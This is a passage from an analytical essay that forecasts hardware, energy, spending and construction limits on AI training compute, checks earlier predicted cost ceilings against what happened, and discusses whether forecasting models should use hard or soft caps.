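Heat limits how fast a chip can run. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because cooling it would have been too awkward, and chip designers have since added processing units instead of raising clock speeds. Markov explains that transistors shrank faster than their power use fell, so designers must leave part of a modern chip, known as dark silicon, idle at any moment. Stacking transistors in layers makes cooling harder, because more heat must leave through the same surface. Heat removal therefore mainly limits each chip's FLOP per second, which in turn affects the cost of hardware.

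### A forecast of when GPUs stop improving

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, estimates how powerful a single GPU can get. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the progress. They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, the lower of which is roughly the size of one silicon atom. The number of cores stops growing when each has about as few transistors as a working core can have. The lowest number in the data is 600,000 transistors per core.

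In 1,000 simulations, the median date for reaching the transistor limit was 2030, and for the core limit 2033. Performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 32-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 7 × 10¹³ on that measure, so the plateau is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's performance.

This is the earliest date in any of these estimates, but it applies less to AI than it seems to. The model uses the 32-bit performance of a GPU's general-purpose cores, while AI training mostly uses specialised circuits that multiply low-precision numbers. The model also leaves out stacked chips and treats manufacturers' process names, such as "3 nm", as approximate transistor sizes. Gates on a 3 nm process are about 48 nanometres apart, so both the starting point and the room for shrinking differ from what the name suggests.

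The write-up converts the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, which looks like a mistake. That is the total number of FLOP a GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs in three years. If the GPU costs $10,000, it delivers 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, around what AI chips already deliver. A cap on FLOP per dollar set at the published figure would be 10,000 times too high.

### Reversible, optical and cold computers

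Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could go below it. Such a reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. It can compute an answer, copy it, and then undo the intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. This takes extra memory and steps.

A related method, adiabatic switching, charges and discharges circuits slowly so that the chip recovers most of the energy. It could help long before chips approach Landauer's minimum, because today's chips waste their energy by discharging wires and transistors abruptly. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because designers would have to rework their circuits substantially. A slower chip also does less work in its lifetime, so the method lowers electricity costs but raises hardware costs, which are currently much larger.

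In a 2014 review, Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in conventional chips, noting that 30–60% of their energy went into wires and the circuits that boost signals along them. Moving a bit erases nothing in principle, but it still uses energy. He also described superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvin and gave off less heat than Landauer's minimum, but they didn't seem to scale to large sizes. The review's age makes it weak evidence about how practical these devices are now.

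Optical links use no energy charging wires. In Ho and colleagues' model, removing the wire term raises the central estimate of the limit about fourfold, from 4.7 × 10¹⁵ to about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. The gain on memory traffic could be larger, since sending a bit off the chip electrically takes 1,000 to 10,000 femtojoules.

Cooling a computer lowers kT, but a refrigerator must then move the heat back to room temperature. At 4 kelvin the minimum energy per erased bit is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but an ideal refrigerator uses 74 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes. The total equals the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators use more work. Cold circuits can still save energy if they leak less and run at lower voltage, but they don't lower the minimum total energy per erased bit for computers on Earth.

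### Are chips close to the brain's limit?

The brain uses about 20 watts, so on Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second it does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, 35 times as many as an H100. Some people who have studied the comparison think wiring will stop chips from becoming much more efficient than the brain. They argue that a signal must use something like Landauer's minimum energy for every nanometre it travels, since thermal noise can scramble it at each step. Long connections make up much of the brain, and evolution has had a long time to optimise them, so on this view the brain is already near the practical limit.

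The opposing view is that a wire's energy use depends on its capacitance and voltage, neither of which has a minimum of that kind. Today's on-chip wires use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 34 times Landauer's minimum. With the lowest voltage and capacitance in Ho and colleagues' ranges, a wire would use 7% of the minimum. An optical link that used 10 picojoules to send a bit one kilometre would use hundreds of times less energy per nanometre than the minimum.

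The optical example shows that no fixed energy per nanometre applies to every way of sending a bit. The pessimistic view is still plausible for the short, dense wires inside a chip, where optical links are hard to fit because light's wavelength is much larger than a transistor. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is about 90 times the brain's efficiency if brain operations carry about 4 bits of precision, as the estimates they cite suggest. If the brain were the ceiling, chips would reach it in 2036 or 2033. But the brain's FLOP count is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, so a brain-based ceiling could still leave room for a gain of several thousand times.

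### The cap on FLOP per dollar

Cotra capped price instead of energy. According to Epoch AI, her gain of about six OOMs allows for smaller transistors, more specialised chips and economic efficiency. Her model sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. On her original price trend,

years until the cap binds = 2.5 × log₂(10²⁴ / 4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 53

That is 2078, a quarter of a century after her median date for transformative AI.

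Her growth rate matched the historical record. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Another Epoch AI analysis finds faster progress since 2023, with the average dollar spent on AI chips buying 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Most of that gain came when Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation, so extrapolating from three years of data is risky.

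The same analysis supports Cotra's revised starting point of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Over four years at 40% of theoretical speed, that comes to 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Starting from her revised figure, FLOP per dollar would reach the cap in 2070 at her growth rate, or in 2056 at 49% a year.

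The price of electricity probably sets a lower ceiling than Cotra's cap. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity hardly matters today, but a chip that cost nothing to make would still need it. At that price a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules, so

maximum FLOP per dollar = 3.6 × 10⁷ × FLOP per joule

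At the CMOS limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, a dollar's worth of electricity would power 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of Cotra's cap. To reach her cap of 10²⁴ at the same electricity price, chips would have to use no more energy per FLOP than 12,500 bit erasures at Landauer's minimum. Her cap is therefore physically possible, but only with very cheap electricity or a successor to CMOS. Hardware would reach the lower ceiling in 2053 if prices improve at her rate from the revised start, and in 2045 if they improve at 49% a year.

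### The total distance to the limits

Forethought combined hardware limits with the limits on software and production. It estimates that better chips could multiply effective compute by about two OOMs with present technology, using Ho and colleagues' result, and by about six if they approached Landauer's minimum. Its calculation is

3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule / 10¹³ FLOP per joule today ≈ 6.5 OOMs

The starting point overstates the efficiency of today's chips. An H100 does about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule with the 8-bit numbers that Forethought assumes, which would put the gap at seven orders of magnitude.

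Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude, through a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity and a roughly 3,000-fold increase in the energy the economy captures, using solar power. Collecting all of the sun's output would add nine more. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity in late 2025, close to 1% of world electricity if they ran continuously. Forethought had assumed 0.1% to 0.3%, so between half and one order of magnitude of the hundredfold rise has already been used up.

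The largest gain Forethought estimates on Earth, about 12 OOMs from better software, is also the least certain. It starts from a guess that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, five OOMs more than the 10²⁴ for a human lifetime, and adds another 4 to 10 OOMs for improving on the brain's data and algorithms. Software, chips and production together come to about 23 OOMs on Earth. Forethought describes the note as rough, and it leaves out regulation and human limits on the pace of progress. The note estimates how far growth could eventually go, but not where growth will be in any given year.

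### Limits that could bind by 2046

Between 2022 and 2046, efficiency would improve about 470-fold at 1.29x a year and 3,200-fold at 1.40x. Only limits within those multiples of the H100's efficiency can slow the trend in the next twenty years.

| Limit on efficiency | Gain over an H100 | Reached at 1.29x a year | Reached at 1.40x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's efficiency | 35x | 2036 | 2033 |
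| CMOS, low estimate | 50x | 2037 | 2034 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 207x | 2043 | 2038 |
| CMOS, high estimate | 1,000x | 2049 | 2043 |
| Reliable switching, 500 per FLOP | 5,500x | 2056 | 2048 |
| Landauer, 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 240,000x | 2070 | 2059 |

Landauer's minimum would constrain hardware by 2046 at the faster rate only if every FLOP erased at least 76,000 bits. A forecaster can ignore it over that period, along with Cotra's price cap. The CMOS limit is worth modelling as an uncertain cap, centred on about 200 times the H100's efficiency with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Memory traffic could slow progress sooner, and adiabatic or optical designs could postpone the limit.

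Once chips reach such a cap, bigger training runs need more electricity. At the central CMOS limit, a 10 GW data centre with today's overheads, running at 40% of theoretical speed, would do about 4 × 10³⁰ 16-bit FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10³³ FLOP in the same time would need about 2.4 terawatts, roughly two-thirds of the electricity the world now generates. Better algorithms could reach the same effective compute with far less power.

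## How have earlier predicted ceilings held up?

Most of the caps described so far concern the 2030s or later, so nobody can check them yet. But forecasters have predicted ceilings on AI training since 2018, and several of the dates they gave have passed.

### Four forecasts of unaffordable training runs

The early forecasts extrapolate from a single measurement. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth rate of 11.5x a year. That compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. OpenAI expected cost to limit this growth eventually, but thought absolute limits were "far away", because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware and the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars.

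At that growth rate, if computing gets ten times cheaper every four to twelve years, the cost of the largest run grows 6.5x to 9.5x a year. It would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in about six years.

Carey (2018) made this argument two months later in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and calculated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment, and a company at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach the company limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in five to six. If hardware unexpectedly became 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could continue for another three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional committee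 that he expected the trend to last five more years, which Carey called a bold prediction.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated what runs would cost if the trend continued. They used Google's rental rates, about $450 for a petaFLOPS-day (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). One run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

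Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of one frontier model could pass US GDP around the mid-2030s. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports his warning and a newer estimate of the trend, with compute growing 4x a year, efficiency 1.3x and cost about 3x.

| Forecast | Ceiling | Trend reaches it | Largest run around then |
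|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, company | $20 billion | 2022–2023 | $41 million to somewhat over $100 million |
| Carey, government | $200 billion | 2023–2024 | up to about $220 million |
| Lohn and Musser | US GDP | June 2026 to May 2027 | $600 million to $11 billion |
| Heim | US GDP | mid-2030s | not yet due |

The first row shows the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. The low figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and the high one is based on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it cost "more than" $100 million. The $220 million is the estimate for Grok 3 given earlier.

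The 3.4-month doubling trend broke long before it reached any of the first three ceilings, so none of them stopped it. Carey had called his dates upper bounds and noted that growth might stop sooner, so the outcome doesn't contradict him. But Brockman's prediction failed. Five years after he made it, the trend implied a training run of roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while GPT-4 had used 2 × 10²⁵.

Heim's forecast has held up so far. The extrapolation that Meyer reports reaches $140 billion in 2030. If costs triple every year, that implies about $1.7 billion in 2026, which is within the range for this year's largest run.

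### Did money end the 2018 trend?

Had the 3.4-month doubling trend continued, the largest training run would have reached about 6 × 10³² FLOP by October 2026. Extrapolating more recent trends gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around 100,000 times less.

According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, trained in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser nevertheless wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. By their own figures, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, while the trend implied 20,000 at its release. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, a model 5.5 times too small is only about eight months behind the trend, so a break is easy to miss.

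Part of the break comes from the choice of which models to include. The AlphaGo programs used most of their compute to simulate games, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that they distort the trend on their own. With them, the best fit shows a sudden slowdown around 2018, followed by growth of 3.3x a year. Without them, Epoch AI's best estimate of recent growth is 4x a year, though it warns that the result is sensitive to such choices.

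Leaving out AlphaGo shrinks the slowdown but doesn't remove it. OpenAI roughly estimated that Google's 2016 translation system took 79 petaFLOPS-days to train, almost 14,000 times as much as AlexNet, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. From that system to GPT-4, the doubling time was about six months. The early growth was probably fast because it started from so little. AlexNet ran on two gaming graphics cards, and moving from two chips to several hundred was cheap but could happen only once.

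Cost is a poor explanation for why compute fell below the trend in the years just after 2017. Staying on the trend in mid-2020 would have cost $9.4 million at cloud prices, which a large technology company could easily have paid. Delivery times don't explain it either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no delay for developers who rent less than $30 million of computing, compared with one to two years for a $3 billion data centre.

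Money becomes a better explanation from the end of 2021, when staying on the trend would have cost over $450 million. Probably nobody spent that much on one run until 2025 or later. If budgets were the limit, the ceiling in 2021 was tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of times lower than Carey's $20 billion, and it was set by what companies thought a model was worth. That ceiling has kept rising. Epoch AI has estimated that spending on large training runs grows 2.4x a year, and its more recent estimate is 3.5x.

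Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend would break, but they wrongly expected progress to then depend much more on efficient algorithms and specialised models than on larger runs. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* still described demand for the largest models as slowing. Yet compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

They also thought that the difficulty of coordinating many chips was "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. Their example of a large system, Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing, used 4,480 GPUs. Leading AI supercomputers now have more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. On the other hand, they estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only twice what GPT-4 used.

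### Cotra and the superforecasters

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run in 2025 was too high, but not by much. Grok 3's compute cost about $220 million, or $440 million to $660 million at the rental prices Cotra used.

The persuasion tournament's superforecasters gave a median of $35 million for the end of 2024, about a sixth of Grok 3's cost. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they stopped updating on 31 October 2022. Their forecast was probably already too low by then, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 at a cost of $41 million, which was not public. A general bias towards slow progress doesn't explain the error, because the same superforecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the actual price was $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What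 did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Company insiders erred in the opposite direction, by predicting too much spending. In August 2023, Meyer reports, Amodei suggested that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. The cluster that trained Grok 3 cost perhaps $4 billion to $5 billion to build, so his forecast was much closer if he meant the full cost of the hardware rather than one training run's share of it.

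Cotra and the superforecasters erred more on the growth rate than on the starting level. With a doubling time of 8.4 years, the superforecasters' $35 million grows to $41 million in 2026, which is at least 15 times too low. Cotra's projected spending grows about 1.3x a year if it doubles every 2.5 years, as Hadshar lists it, or 1.4x if it doubles every two years, while actual spending has grown 2.4x to 3.5x a year.

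### Errors in the cap and errors in the growth rate

The date at which a trend reaches a cap is roughly

years until the cap binds = log₁₀(cap / current level) / (OOMs of growth per year)

If a cap is wrong by a factor of ten, the date when the trend reaches it shifts by the time the trend takes to grow tenfold. That is 11 months if compute doubles every 3.4 months, just over two years if costs grow 2.7x a year, and about eight years if spending doubles every 2.5 years, the rate Hadshar lists among Cotra's inputs. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's cost at 2.2% of GDP a year, nearly three times Berg and Ho's figure, but on their trend this mistake shifted the date by only five months.

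An error in the assumed growth rate affects the whole predicted time to the ceiling. In Lohn and Musser's projection, costs passed US GDP in mid-2026. With this year's estimated costs and growth of 2.7x a year, they would pass it between about 2035 and 2038, close to Heim's date.

*Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, an Epoch AI study using data up to 2022, estimates that training costs grew by 0.49 OOMs a year for all systems but only 0.2 for large systems since 2015. Starting from a $3.27 million run, costs would pass 1% of US GDP in 2032 at the faster rate and in about 2046 at the slower one. The choice of rate moves the date more than a tenfold change in the cap would at either rate. Spending on large runs has since grown at 0.4 to 0.5 OOMs a year, so the faster rate was the better guide.

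The 1% cap remains untested, because the largest run costs at most about 1/28 of it. The record is good evidence that people forecast growth rates badly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether 1% is the right cap.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, proposed a doubling every year and projected it ten years ahead. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Like the AI compute trend, growth in transistor counts slowed to about half its early rate and then continued.

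Engineers have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In the early 1980s, many thought light could not print features much smaller than a micron (1,000 nanometres), but by the late 2000s manufacturers were using it to print features under 50 nanometres. In 2005 Gordon Moore gave the trend another 10 to 20 years before it reached a fundamental limit. In 2013 Robert Colwell, who had led the design of several Intel processors, picked 2020 as the earliest date for calling it dead.

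Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or about one every two years. Growth since then depends on whether transistors are counted per chip or per piece of silicon. Nvidia's B200 reached 208 billion in 2024 by joining two pieces with 104 billion each, a gain of 30% per piece in two years.

One predicted limit, on chips' power density, did take effect. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel pointed out that if chips kept getting hotter at the same rate, they would match a nuclear reactor's power density by 2005 and the sun's surface by 2015. Engineers had been lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a smaller transistor used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because lower voltages caused too much leakage, noise and unreliability,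 as CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* explains. Clock speeds levelled off, and designers added processor cores instead.

Gelsinger's argument has the same form as a warning that training will cost more than US GDP. In both cases, the absurd result shows that something must change, but not that progress must stop. A forecaster who capped clock speed in 2001 would have been right, but would have been wrong to apply the same cap to total computing power, because AI training benefits from more cores almost as much as from faster ones.

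### Peak oil

The geophysicist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, forecast in 1956 when American oil production would peak. He assumed that production follows a bell-shaped curve, and that the area under the curve equals all the oil that anyone will ever recover. Production then peaks when about half the oil is gone. In later work he used the logistic curve for cumulative production:

Q(t) = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

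M is the ceiling (here, total recoverable oil), k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the year when production peaks and cumulative production reaches M/2.

By the end of 1955, Americans had extracted about 52 billion barrels and were extracting 2.5 billion a year. With a logistic curve, these two numbers and an assumed total determine the date of the peak:

| Assumed total (billion barrels) | Peak on a logistic curve | Hubbert's forecast |
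|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1964 | about 1965 |
| 200 | 1972 | about 1970 |
| 400 | 1990 | – |

Hubbert took his totals from geologists' estimates of how much oil was in the ground. Both of his forecasts used the same production data, so they differed only because he assumed different totals.

Hubbert's reputation rests on American oil production peaking in 1970, as he had forecast using his higher estimate of the country's total recoverable oil. Production fell to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008, but after companies learned to extract oil from shale, it rose above 13 million in 2024, exceeding the 1970 peak of 9.6 million. The country has now produced well over 200 billion barrels, more than that higher estimate. For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and forecast a peak of about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000. Actual production that year was about twice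 that, and it kept rising.

The amount of recoverable oil depends on the price and on drilling technology, so it was never a fixed physical quantity. Cotra's spending cap of 1% of GDP similarly depends on what people expect to gain.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

A forecaster might hope to avoid judging the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to the data. The trouble is that the curve's growth rate at any moment is

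growth rate = k × (1 − Q/M)

When a quantity Q is at 1% of its ceiling M, it grows only 1% more slowly than it would without a ceiling, so the data contain almost no information about M until Q is a substantial fraction of M.

For example, one quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and early growth of 3.06x a year, and another has a ceiling of 100,000 and early growth of 3x:

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 100,000 |
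|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 452 | 724 |
| 8 | 886 | 6,157 |
| 10 | 986 | 37,100 |

One ceiling is a hundred times the other, but the curves differ by at most 4% over the first five data points, so a forecaster could not distinguish them using measurements with 10% errors. By year 6 they differ by a factor of 1.6, but OpenAI aimed only to get its compute estimates right to within a factor of two or three. With errors of that size, a forecaster would need several more years of data to distinguish them, and by then the lower curve has almost stopped growing.

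In a 1994 paper, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured this problem by fitting logistic curves to about 35,000 sets of simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. AI compute data are less accurate than that, and a forecaster can't tell whether they cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling.

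Data that seem to be levelling off can mislead as well. Early in 2021, the largest training runs had barely grown for three years, and a logistic curve fitted to them would probably have put the ceiling just above GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much in 2022. A forecaster in 2021 could have suspected that the ceiling was too low by looking beyond the compute data, since GPT-3 had cost less than $5 million and several of the companies that might train its successor held more than $50 billion in cash.

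## How hard or soft should a cap be?

Hubbert's estimate of the total recoverable oil in the United States seemed to be fixed by geology until drillers learned to extract oil from shale. Forecasters can't test a ceiling in advance, but they can ask what someone would have to do to exceed it.

### What it would take to exceed a ceiling

The table runs from the hardest ceilings to the softest, with dates from the estimates given earlier.

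| What it would take | Example | Trend reaches it | Suitable cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New physics | Minimum heat from erasing a bit | 2059–2070 | Fixed level |
| New technology | Energy efficiency of CMOS chips | 2038–2043 | Uncertain level |
| Time to build | Chip factories, power stations | This decade | Maximum growth rate |
| A decision to spend more | 1% of US GDP | 2030–2033 | Wide range of levels |

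None of the limits likely to stop the trend before 2035 is a law of nature. Even a thermodynamic cap based on Landauer's minimum depends partly on technology, because it assumes that nobody builds a practical reversible computer.

How hard a construction limit should be depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so no amount of spending can add one within two years, and in a two-year forecast the limit is almost as firm as a physical one. Over fifteen years, the industry could build three generations of factories one after another. Power and chips therefore limit how fast compute grows much more than how high it eventually gets.

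A spending cap set as a share of GDP is the softest kind of cap, because spending can exceed 1% of GDP whenever investors or a legislature are willing to pay. Chips and electricity still take years to supply, so a forecaster who lifts the spending cap in a scenario should keep the limits on how fast chip and power supply can grow.

### Lead times grow with scale

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these building limits tighten as projects get bigger. One reason is that investors don't know what a much larger model would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost around $10 trillion, which few investors would risk all at once. Edelman and Ho expect them to fund perhaps ten times more compute, see what the resulting product earns, and then decide about the next step.

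Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that nobody has built yet. The lead time is the period between planning a project and deploying the resulting model:

| Compute investment | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented GPUs | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
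| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | An upgraded chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The factory figures are based on how long it takes to get equipment and construct buildings. Chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and reaching a good yield brings the total to about two years. TSMC's Arizona factory is expected to take about three years to build, not counting time for permits. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, while a $300 billion order might require tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs.

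The lead time rises by about four and a half years between $30 million and $300 billion, so each tenfold increase adds roughly one year. Edelman and Ho apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. That trend leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and they estimate that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion at 2.2x a year takes 5.3 years, which gives the first date, late 2030. The second, 2035, is harder to reproduce, and Edelman and Ho don't give a formula. The increase is only 1.8 factors of ten, so one extra year for each gives late 2032. One way to get 2035 is to count the lead time from $30 million, which makes the wait at $1 trillion 4.5 years, and add all of it to late 2030. But OpenAI had already reached $15 billion despite the 2.7-year wait at that scale, so this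 counts part of the delay twice. A delay of about two years fits Edelman and Ho's numbers better than one of five. At the end of the article they also refer to eight months per tenfold increase, with four as a plausible alternative. Eight months would delay the cluster by only a little over a year.

Their argument covers a developer's total compute. They thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of that total.

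Edelman and Ho raise several objections themselves, though they still expect a slowdown. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes about two years. A government programme could pay to shorten the waits, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. If benchmarks became good predictors of revenue, investors wouldn't need to wait for deployment.

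Overlapping projects are a further difficulty, because a developer that orders a larger cluster every year receives a larger one every year, however long each takes to arrive. If waits grow longer, so do the gaps between deliveries, but the effect is large only if investors refuse to fund the next project until they have seen returns from the last, and in a boom they may fund it sooner.

The evidence since then shows no slowdown at the leading developers. Their compute spending is growing 3x to 4x a year, faster than the 2.2x in the 2025 projection. Some suppliers have also expanded quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching the equivalent of two million H100s.

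Chip spending across the industry seems to be growing more slowly, at only about 1.7x a year, which is the 2.5x annual growth in computing power sold divided by the 1.5x improvement in performance per dollar. The leading developers are outgrowing the industry, which they can't do indefinitely. It is also early to judge the forecast, because chips delivered in 2026 reflect decisions investors made at least a year earlier.

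### Capping growth instead of size

A forecaster can turn the lead-time argument into a limit on growth. At 2.2x a year, compute takes 2.9 years to grow tenfold. If each further factor of ten adds a year to that, then for a stock worth C dollars

years per tenfold = 2.9 + log₁₀(C / $15 billion)

maximum growth per year = 10^(1 / years per tenfold)

The stock can grow by at most 2.2x a year when it is worth $15 billion, 1.8x at $150 billion and 1.6x at $1.5 trillion. In a simulation, the stock grows at the trend rate or this maximum rate, whichever is smaller. The maximum falls continuously as the stock grows, so the model should recalculate it in very short steps, such as a day.

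The next table starts from $15 billion in mid-2025 and compares this rule with a fixed cap of $1 trillion.

| Mid-year | Trend | Fixed cap | Growth cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $73 billion | $73 billion | $62 billion |
| 2029 | $350 billion | $350 billion | $210 billion |
| 2031 | $1.7 trillion | $1 trillion | $610 billion |
| 2033 | $8.2 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 2035 | $40 trillion | $1 trillion | $4.0 trillion |

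The fixed cap has no effect until late 2030, when it stops growth completely, whereas the growth cap slows the trend from the start but never stops it. If the real obstacle is construction time, a forecast that uses the fixed cap will be too high in 2029 and too low in 2035.

The growth cap needs to be paired with a spending cap, because it still allows one company $4 trillion of compute in 2035. That would be a tenth of US GDP if the economy grows 3% a year, and lead times are no guide to whether anyone would pay for it.

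### The case for a hard cap

A hard cap is easy to explain and check. A reader who thinks Cotra's 1% is too low can replace it with 3% and work out by hand when the new cap would bind. A cap with six parameters is harder to dispute, because few readers will know which parameter to change.

Hard caps also remove absurd results. In *High impact, low probability?*, Dietz (2011) gave a climate model an unbounded distribution for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and one of his 1,000 draws was 29.7°C. Unbounded distributions of spending growth will likewise include some draws in which a training run costs more than the world produces. In the invented 2033 forecast used earlier, which has a median of 10³⁰ FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a small number of enormous draws make the mean 14 times the median.

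The main argument against a hard cap is that it implies more certainty than the forecaster has. Clipping at exactly 1% of GDP assigns zero probability to a training run costing 1.1%, the same as to one costing 100%. Epoch AI's 2023 range for the same ceiling runs from about 0.05% to 5.6% of US GDP. Where the cap is set can also determine the result, a problem climate economists have studied in detail.

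### How the cut-off decides the answer in climate economics

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman asked how much consumption a society should give up today to gain one guaranteed extra unit in the future. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people, and in the standard model its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The answer therefore depends on the chance that future consumption falls almost to zero.

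If future growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, extreme losses become unlikely fast enough to keep the answer finite. But economists have to estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for that uncertainty gives the distribution a fatter tail, so the probability falls more slowly as losses grow. Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the value of the extra unit then grows faster than the probability falls, which makes the answer infinite for any finite amount of data. He called this result the dismal theorem.

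An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor. Weitzman derived the floor from the amount people pay to reduce their risk of death. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 years, the floor is 0.1%. He thought the number of years was probably much higher for a whole civilisation than for one person, and the answer grows without limit as that number rises. In his view, cutting off the distribution doesn't help, because the result then depends on "obscure bounds, truncations" and similar devices. He accepted a bound only where strong prior knowledge limits the damage.

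He also found an easily missed truncation in a chart of climate-sensitivity estimates published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where every distribution stopped at 10°C. Using some of those figures lowered his own estimate of the upper tail.

Dietz ran a climate-economy model to the year 2200 with fat-tailed distributions, and in 5.9% of the draws climate damage reached or exceeded all of the world's consumption. He then capped damage at a maximum share of consumption. Raising the cap from 75% to just under 100% increased the estimated cost of climate change from 11.7% to 19.5% of present GDP per head. The cost levelled off near 20% because the cap affected only a small fraction of the draws. The rate at which the model discounts future welfare mattered just as much. With the cap at 99%, raising that rate from 0.1% to 1.5% a year cut the cost from 15.5% to 8.4%.

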